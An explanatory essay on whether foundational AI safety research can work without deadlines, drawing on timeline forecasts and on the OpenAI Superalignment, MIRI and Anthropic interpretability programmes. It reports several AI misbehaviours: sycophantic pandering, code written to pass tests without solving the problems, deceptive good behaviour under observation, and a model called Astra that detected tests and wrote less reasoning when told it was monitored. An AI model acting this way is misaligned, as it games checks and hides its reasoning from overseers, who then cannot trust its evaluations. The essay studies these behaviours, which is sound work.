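# Can AI safety research proceed without a deadline when powerful systems may arrive first?

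## What a deadline-free research strategy is

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does not cause serious harm, and how to tell whether a system is safe. Many research plans set a deadline because the planners expect powerful AI within some number of years and want results before then. A deadline-free strategy is a plan that sets no such date and continues until researchers have solved the problem.

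Suppose a group of researchers expects to need 20 years to learn how to check, with high confidence, what an AI system will do. They also expect that in 5 years other people will build systems dangerous enough to need that check. If both estimates are right, the answer will come 15 years too late. Even working twice as fast, they would need 10 years. They could switch to a question with a quicker answer, carry on and hope that the 5-year estimate is wrong, find a way to work four times as fast, or persuade the builders to wait. A deadline-free strategy rules out only the first option, switching questions.

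### Basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the literature has many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so most current research aims only at getting AI to behave as intended. The choice of definition affects how long the research will take, because the wider one requires finding out what goals a system has, which nobody yet knows how to do.

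Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. The frontier changes as more capable models are built, so a safety method that works on this year's models may fail on the next ones. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and it is far beyond the present frontier.

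Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If each generation helps build a more capable one, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the safety approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think a runaway loop of this kind is plausible. It would leave people very little calendar time to notice a new problem and react. Automation might also speed up safety research, so it could affect both durations in the example above.

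In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a given level of AI will arrive. The level matters as much as the date. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that by 2030 a system will match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* instead defines its threshold by AI's effect on the world, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. It does so because events after that point are likely to disrupt any plan that has not yet produced results. For a safety researcher, the relevant timeline is the one for a system that would be dangerous without research that hasn't been done yet.

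### What makes a problem foundational

A foundational problem is a basic question about how to build or verify safe AI that no one yet knows how to solve. Plenty of other safety work can use established methods. Casper and colleagues judge that developers could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents through further training, deliberate attacks on the system before release, and monitoring. Engineers can plan this kind of work, though it may be laborious and companies may neglect it.

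Specifying a system's goals is a foundational problem. Even with a single user whose preferences are fixed and well defined, a small error in the written objective can produce bad results if the system optimises for exactly what is written. Developers who train a chatbot to say things that users approve of can end up with one that panders to each user's opinions. In another case that Casper and colleagues describe, an AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problems. One proposed remedy is to have the system treat the user's goals as unknown and infer them from what the user does. The difficulty remains, because people's preferences can be incomplete and can change under the influence of the system that is trying to learn them. When a system has many users, they also disagree with one another. Casper and colleagues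 call this disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, though voting and similar procedures offer compromises that people accept. A research plan that runs until someone solves specification therefore needs a definition of what would count as solving it.

The other standard example is verifying what a trained network is doing. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but training adjusts billions of numbers in a network until its outputs are good, and nobody chooses the resulting mechanism. Interpretability researchers try to work out that mechanism by examining the network's internals. Watching a system's behaviour is a poor substitute when the worry is deception, because a deceptive system would behave well under observation. In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, had searched one medium-sized model and found more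 than 30 million "features", combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the share found would be about 3 per cent.

Engineers can put numerical bounds on the risk that a jet engine or nuclear reactor will fail. Casper and colleagues say that current methods cannot give comparably strong assurance about how frontier AI systems will behave, and that it is unclear whether examining a model's internals reveals much more than simpler tests do. Nobody can yet say which line of research will provide that assurance, or whether any existing one will.

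### Ending on a date and ending on a condition

OpenAI once set a deadline for solving a problem of this kind. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030, so the deadline fell within the period when it might arrive. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that allocation.

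The announcement's terms are more informative about deadlines than the broken promise, which mostly reflects on OpenAI. According to a footnote, solving the problem included producing evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community. If the team fell short of very high confidence, OpenAI hoped the findings would let everyone "plan appropriately". The deadline therefore applied only to the research. OpenAI did not commit to holding back superintelligence if the problem was still unsolved in July 2027.

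A plan can also end when a condition is met, instead of on a set date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* for public signature. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It names no year. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the proposal is not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement does not set out a research programme, but the prohibition would give safety researchers as long as they need.

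A weakness of conditions is that somebody has to judge when they have been met. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Without a standard like this, a condition can be too vague to restrict anyone or too strict ever to be met. Funders face a related problem, because a plan with no end date has no obvious point at which to judge it a failure. They can still set budgets and milestones and drop unproductive lines of work, but they no longer assume that the whole problem will be solved by a particular year.

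### Three versions of the strategy

**The simplest version is to work at the problem's own pace and accept that the answer may be late.** It requires nothing from anyone outside the research group, and it clearly makes sense if dangerous systems may be decades away. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a short post on an online forum, gives an argument for it even if they are close. Suppose a researcher believes that catastrophe is likely soon and that nothing achievable in the near term would make it less likely. Near-term work is then worthless by assumption, while long-term work has at least some value because the catastrophe might not come when expected. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the second belief. If near-term work has even a modest chance of helping, the researcher must again compare two uncertain bets. The post itself does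 not adopt the pessimistic view, and it favours funding a range of projects.

A different defence doesn't rely on pessimism. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov argues that people can still hand an unfinished research programme to AI systems once those systems can do research, and that without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. On this view, being late does less harm than it seems to. This assumes that capable and sufficiently trustworthy AI researchers will exist for a useful length of time before the dangerous systems do.

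**Researchers can work at the pace the problem requires and make development wait.** They, or people acting on their behalf, try to delay the arrival of powerful systems. They might seek pacing, which slows the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it; a pause, which temporarily stops the development of more capable models; or a halt, which has no fixed end date and lasts until stated safety conditions are met. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that spent years on the mathematical foundations of AI safety, has since adopted this position.

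Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview recorded in June 2026 that he expects superintelligence in two to three years, though he says it could take 10 to 20. He wants governments to slow development now while researchers pursue a much broader mix of theory and experiment. This version of a deadline-free strategy assumes that someone has the power to impose or negotiate a delay, that the delay will last long enough, and that safety research will continue in the meantime. Irving is fairly hopeful about the first assumption. He thinks fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could slow things down if they agreed to, though he says the company heads do not want to hear this.

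**A deadline-free strategy continues long-term research while always keeping the best current answer ready.** *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this "anytime preparedness". In the long term, Bengio and colleagues aim to train an AI from scratch to estimate how probable statements are, with no goals of its own. They expect it to come with much stronger safety guarantees than present models. In the short term, they plan to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail, a component that estimates how badly things could go if another AI carried out a given request. The guardrail would be the protection available if dangerous systems arrived before the long-term work was finished.

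Shah and colleagues also want an "anytime" approach, but a narrower one, limited to measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already build models. They leave out foundational research, which they say could take many years and might bring greater safety benefits. That is a reasonable division of labour as long as someone else does the foundational research.

The third version assumes that partial answers reduce the danger enough to be worthwhile, that short-term work leaves enough people and money for long-term work, and that the current answer stays roughly valid as systems improve. Shah and colleagues state the last assumption openly. They assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not cause large jumps in capability, so that tests on today's models provide some evidence about the next ones.

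Irving doubts that this will hold once models surpass the people supervising them, which is when it matters most. All the existing evidence comes from models that are below human level in important respects, and he expects a marked change after that point. He gave Reed an example from a Google DeepMind project around 2022, in which a model was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it stayed polite on the factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. This is one anecdote about an old model, and Irving concedes that better models may generalise better, but it shows how good behaviour in one domain can fail to carry over to another.

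A person can hold more than one of these positions. For example, someone can argue for a slowdown and still want a stopgap in case the argument fails.

### The viability test

The idea of choosing a strategy by comparing how long the research will take with how long until strong AI arrives is at least a decade old. In *AI timelines and strategies*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Sarah Constantin (2015) supposed that a basic research programme on AI safety would take 10 to 20 years. She wrote that such research was relatively pointless if strong AI was 10 years off and a good idea if it was around 50 years off, but could wait if it was more than 100 years off.

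Constantin noted that most surveys of AI researchers at the time put strong AI in the mid-to-late 21st century, and most of her essay considered what would follow if they were right. In that case the field should expect at least one "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. Safety researchers might keep working through it while other AI research stood still, which would give them a delay that nobody had to negotiate. Her own figures also show how much the answer can depend on the estimates. A programme begun when she wrote would have finished between 2025 and 2035, a range that now spans the dates when Shah and colleagues and Irving think very powerful systems are plausible.

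Constantin compared research time with arrival time. If deliberate delay is also an option, a deadline-free strategy is viable when the research time is shorter than the arrival time plus any delay that someone can secure. The group with a 20-year programme and 5 years until powerful systems arrive needs more than 15 years of delay, a much shorter programme, or some of each.

The same test applies to real estimates. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, about one to two years after he wrote. He believed export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they might use part of it to get interpretability ready.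 Even if they used all of it, researchers would have about four years in total, less than the five to ten he expected interpretability to need.

That calculation is unfavourable to him because it compares his earliest date for powerful AI with a cautious date for the research. He also regarded each advance in interpretability as useful in itself, and Anthropic had a lesser goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which would fit the time available. Whether a programme passes the test can therefore depend on how much it must achieve to count as finished. Nobody knows any of the three durations in advance, so in practice the test gives a probability of finishing in time.

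## Why foundational safety research is hard to schedule

A project manager sets a completion date by listing the tasks, estimating how long each will take and working out which ones depend on others. Nobody can write that list for a foundational problem. Researchers often learn what the second task is only by finishing the first, and sometimes they find that the first was the wrong one.

Interpretability research shows why foundational work is hard to schedule. Researchers initially hoped to match single neurons to single concepts, and in image-recognition networks they found some that fitted, such as a neuron that responded to cars. When Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, as Amodei recounts, most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them, which researchers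 call superposition. This blocked progress until Anthropic and other groups found that sparse autoencoders, an existing signal-processing technique, could pick out combinations of neurons that matched cleaner concepts. Later work traced "circuits", the steps by which a model gets from a question to an answer. A schedule drawn up in 2020 could not have included time for getting past superposition in language models, because nobody had yet encountered it there.

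### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some research also needs serial time, which is calendar time that extra researchers cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 person-years into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. These four can run side by side, but extra staff cannot shorten any of them, so the whole programme takes at least 25 years.

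If powerful AI is 26 years away, the programme finishes with a year to spare. Suppose a research project completes all 900 years of divisible work but also brings powerful AI forward by two years. Only 24 years remain, and the programme fails. Soares was answering AI researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helps alignment more. Their argument relied on a version of differential technological development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In his model, a project can add far more to alignment than to capabilities, measured in person-years, and still make alignment less likely to be ready in time.

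The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. The argument requires only that one essential part of the work be serial. He thinks finding the right concepts for understanding minds and goals is serial, whereas many people can observe the behaviour of existing AI systems at once. He sees past scientific fields that grew up around subtly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, replaced them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, however many people join the field. Engineering is usually easier to divide up, and technology has advanced quickly in wartime, but engineers can divide the work only once somebody knows roughly what to build.

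One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update replied that conceptual progress can also be sudden. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then Einstein published special relativity and several other major results in a single year. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and thought that a solution or a large reduction in confusion was possible within 10 years. On this view, adding people helps, provided they think differently from those already working on the problem. The example also partly supports Soares, since the breakthrough came only after decades of unsuccessful searching, and on either account a physicist in 1890 could not have predicted when it would come.

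### Systems that researchers cannot yet test

Some safety research cannot begin until the systems it concerns exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, extra money in 2023 would not have brought this work forward much, because its start depended on how quickly companies made models more capable.

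OpenAI's 2023 plan for aligning superintelligence also depended on an AI that did not exist when the company set its four-year goal. OpenAI intended to build a system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The company also warned that assumptions behind current methods might later break down, such as the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine the people supervising them.

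The main objection to Soares comes from people who draw the opposite lesson from this. They argue that if progress comes from experiments on real systems, developers should build AI up to the edge of danger, stop there, and study it. Few calendar years might remain, but the world's best researchers would take the problem seriously and funding would follow. Interpretability research offers some support for this view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, written in September 2026, methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models. Researchers who had only the simple networks would not have discovered this.

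Soares doubts that there would be much time once developers were on the verge of building powerful systems. Several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, AI researchers publish most of their important ideas, computer security is poor, and some enthusiasts would carry on regardless. Even if everyone did stop for a few years, an influx of new researchers would be enough only if little serial work was left. In his model, experiments help complete the 900 person-years of work but not the 25-year pieces.

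The answer therefore depends mainly on how much serial work is left, and people who follow the field closely give very different estimates. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Their answers differ partly because Amodei is discussing how to greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland is discussing how to make it very small.

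### Knowing when the work is finished

Safety researchers cannot check their results as reliably as mathematicians can check a proof, and some of their checks are getting worse as models improve. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from December 2026, describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. The testers found that about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. They could also read its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote down much less when they told it that someone was reading the log. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe.

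Any research plan built on milestones has a problem if the team can't tell whether its alignment method works. The team may be unable to prove that a working method works, and a failing method could still pass every test. The team could also pass a milestone with one model and have to revisit it when the next model can recognise the test.

### A base rate from mathematics

When planners cannot list the steps in a project, they can look at how long similar projects took. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), an AI Impacts analysis, does this for conjectures, which are precise statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. AI Impacts had collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that also uses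 data from unfinished cases. For example, a conjecture still open after 80 years counts as taking more than 80 years to resolve.

The results fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures would still be open after that time. If a foundational safety problem behaved the same way, the chance of solving it would be about 6% within 10 years and 11% within 20. The curve also implies that a problem that has been open for 50 years has the same chance of being solved in the next 10 as one posed today, so a research team could never say that an answer was due.

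Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had earlier used a similar Wikipedia list. They could date 144 conjectures, 60 resolved and 84 open. Their simplest model gave each conjecture a 1% chance of resolution per year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 10% chance of being resolved within 10 years and 18% within 20, well above what the AI Impacts curve gives.

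Such a model is also easy to misuse. Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly, by 2024. A 1% annual rate gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still open when they wrote. The same rate gives only about 11% for the 12 years that remained, and nobody settled it in that time.

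Both studies come with strong caveats. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list omits many conjectures that mathematicians resolved within a few years or decades, because easy conjectures rarely become famous. This would make the typical wait look too long. Bergal notes that people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make it look too short. The number of mathematicians has also grown enormously, and Hisano and Sornette conclude that the data are too sparse and conditions too changeable for a meaningful estimate of the true distribution of waiting times. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that AI systems have since begun solving long-open problems, so the historical rate may no longer hold even in mathematics.

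Mathematics is also only loosely comparable to safety research. Safety researchers do not always need anything as strict as a proof, which should make their work quicker. But a conjecture has an exact statement and an agreed test of success, and alignment has neither. Bergal offers the figures only as a starting point, to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble those in mathematics. They are a reason to ask for specific evidence when somebody promises a foundational result within five or ten years, but they are too weak to support a forecast of when one will arrive.

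### MIRI judges that the field will be late

MIRI is the clearest case of a group that worked on foundational problems for years and then decided that its answers would come too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It spent several years mainly building a community around risks from AI, then concentrated from 2013 on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised agent would reason, make decisions and hold goals. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme that involved more engineering.

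In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme, the 2017 push, "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it, and later stopped supporting agent foundations work because its leaders had too little hope in it.

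In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI went further, calling it "very unlikely" that the alignment field as a whole would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and communications higher priorities than research, and it now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented, arguing that research was still MIRI's main advantage over the medium to long term.

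The 2024 verdict combined two judgements, that research was slow and that timelines were short. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long human-level AI would take to arrive, and their answers had a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. If they had expected it to take 50 years, they might have carried on despite the same slow progress.

MIRI's account is good evidence about its own programmes, because the people who ran them had every reason to hope for a better result, but it is weaker evidence about other people's. MIRI's leaders thought that most other researchers were avoiding the hard parts of the problem, and someone who disagrees about which parts are hard will give their forecast less weight. Even if MIRI was right about that, only a handful of people with similar ideas had attempted those parts. Some of MIRI's leaders believe the remaining work will take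 even longer. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people should find ways to enhance human cognition before they attempt alignment.

### OpenAI withdraws support from Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years, until July 2027, but lasted only ten months. In 2023, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomed the money and attention but questioned whether the plan to automate alignment research made the hard parts of the problem any easier. The team never got far enough to test that criticism. In May 2024, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work.

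Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from anonymous sources that company leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One source said OpenAI had never explained how it would count the promised 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a token amount until the last year. Most of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas needed computing power it lacked.

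Leike said publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. After he left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It is better evidence of another risk to long research programmes, that the sponsor's priorities will change before the results arrive. Support ended before a quarter of the time had passed. A funder who wants to guard against this can ask for a budget in fixed amounts with a payment schedule, which the announcement did not include.

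### Anthropic's interpretability target

The third programme has kept its sponsor so far. In April 2025, when Amodei announced the 2027 target of reliably detecting most model problems, he could cite some practical results. In one experiment, a team had deliberately given a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams identified the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools.

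Astral Codex Ten's account of the same period is much gloomier. After the excitement over sparse autoencoders in 2023, teams that mapped the same model reported different results. Concepts that had looked precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text or to passages with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors built from these maps generally did no better than simpler methods. In 2024 and 2025, researchers were confused again and gave up looking for a single technique that would explain everything. By September 2026, they had a wider range of methods and the field had started to feel exciting again.

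Amodei set his target during this slump, writing that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He may yet be right, and as the head of a company that invests heavily in the work, he sees results that a blogger does not. Still, two informed people described the same field this differently at about the same time, which suggests that even people close to the work find it hard to estimate how far off a foundational result is.

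The target has not clearly failed, partly because its wording is imprecise. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, now weeks away, or its end, and Amodei did not define "most model problems". The available accounts describe renewed progress and more tools, but nothing close to reliable detection of most problems. Meanwhile, the models have improved faster. Amodei had described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In November 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Interpretability could meet its original schedule and still be further behind than Amodei expected, because it has to work on the models that exist when it is ready.

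### Problems that remain after alignment

Even if researchers solve alignment, a safe future might need more research. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* uses "post-alignment problems" to mean the other ways AI could permanently ruin the future. It gives an incomplete list of eight, including misuse, the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, a gradual loss of human power, permanent mass unemployment and large moral mistakes. It concludes that if AI transforms the world within a decade, direct research will not solve these problems in time.

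Foundational safety research is hard to schedule partly because nobody knows how much work its problems need or how to measure progress on them. Philosophers have made very little progress on similar questions in 300 years. Getting even one problem wrong could also be catastrophic, while most research addresses only one at a time. Suppose there are eight independent problems, each with an 80% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all eight in time is 0.8^8, or about 17%. This exaggerates the difficulty because the real problems are not independent, and a single advance or a better institution could help with several. But the odds still fall when a plan needs several uncertain projects to finish by the same date.

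The essay considers four alternatives. People could study which approach would help with all the problems at once, pause AI until they have answers, use human-level AI to find the answers before anyone builds superintelligence, or steer superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. The author prefers a pause but doubts that one is achievable or that people would use it well, because most of them care little about questions such as AI welfare. Using AI to find the answers is difficult because it will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy. Developers also lack a way to train it in philosophy, since experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate but may be unable to say whether he is better than Hume.

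Some readers replied that several of these are problems of government more than of philosophy. That seems right for misuse and much of the unemployment problem, where people can propose laws and see whether they work. Being able to test laws makes those problems easier to track, but it also supports the essay's claim that research alone will not solve them.

The best reply is that only alignment has to be finished before superintelligence arrives, because a superintelligence with good values would solve the remaining problems. The author answers that "alignment" can mean building an AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it, or building one that does what people want. Nearly all current research pursues the second goal. Such an AI would work on the welfare of animals or of other AI systems only if the people directing it wanted it to, and almost everyone could already care more about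 those problems than they do.

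## Estimating the time available and the chance of finishing first

A safety method is useful only while people can still apply it, so researchers' deadline is whatever event makes that impossible. Forecasters give dates for several such events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists six things that a "timeline" can count down to, including the first system with some capability, the moment AI research no longer needs people, and the point of no return, after which human decisions cannot change the outcome. A planner has to choose one before looking up a forecast.

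### Which event ends the time available

One candidate for the deadline is the full automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. AI could then design its own successors, and people might have little chance to correct a misaligned one. On this view, an alignment method has to be ready before then.

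Superintelligence would come later than automated researchers. Its arrival is the better deadline for a planner who expects automated researchers to be weak enough, or well enough supervised, that people can keep applying new safety results after those systems arrive.

The time available could also end when a company first uses a dangerous model internally. Companies use new models for their own research before releasing them. According to dates the AI Futures Project gave in August 2026, Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

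METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anyone who judges progress by public releases would learn of such a crossing weeks or months late, and might never learn of it if the company never released the model.

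A sensible deadline for a research project is the earliest event after which its result would be useless. For example, a way to check models that do AI research has to be ready before companies rely on those models, but a method needed only for superintelligence can come later.

The choice of milestone can move the date by decades, even within one group of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. For AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median date was 2050.

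### What forecasters expect

The 2050 figure comes from a survey of the institute's panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, with results published in June. The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in each of those occupations, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

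The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047 as the corresponding date. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

Company leaders have named much earlier dates. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) collected their public statements about when AI research would be fully automated. One company's leaders said mid-2027, another's said March 2028, and a third's said between 2028 and 2035. Amodei forecast that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030".

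The AI Futures Project now expects something similar. In November 2026, Lifland and five co-authors all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

These dates have moved a great deal. FutureSearch notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the project's forecasters, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers an easier milestone, an "Automated Coder" so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Within about three months, Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from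 early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, Lifland had moved his median for the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, from about 2030 to 2027.

Mowshowitz thinks some people have now overreacted. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

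Some of the recent movement in estimates comes from measurements inside one company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three sets of figures meant to show outsiders how fast AI development is moving. One is an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does.

The estimate uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than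 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extended the trend line and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues used the same data to estimate that what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in late 2027.

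The figures are good evidence that automation is spreading quickly, but weaker evidence about when it will be complete. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The last level may also be the hardest to reach, and the data contain no examples of it.

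The share of the work that AI does is also different from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go ten times as fast. If AI instantly did only half the work, research would go twice as fast.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but its evaluators would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz quotes them as saying that most of the present acceleration probably comes from AI, and that they saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. They also said that their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence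 the evaluators had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

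### Why the answers differ

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. A system could automate AI research without matching professionals in every other desk job, and it could do both inside a company well before it went on sale or most of a panel agreed that it counted as AGI. Forecasts of vaguer events cause more confusion. In November, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. When another reader asked what people mean by humanity losing control, an OpenAI employee answered that some mean human extinction and others mean a gradual loss of influence.

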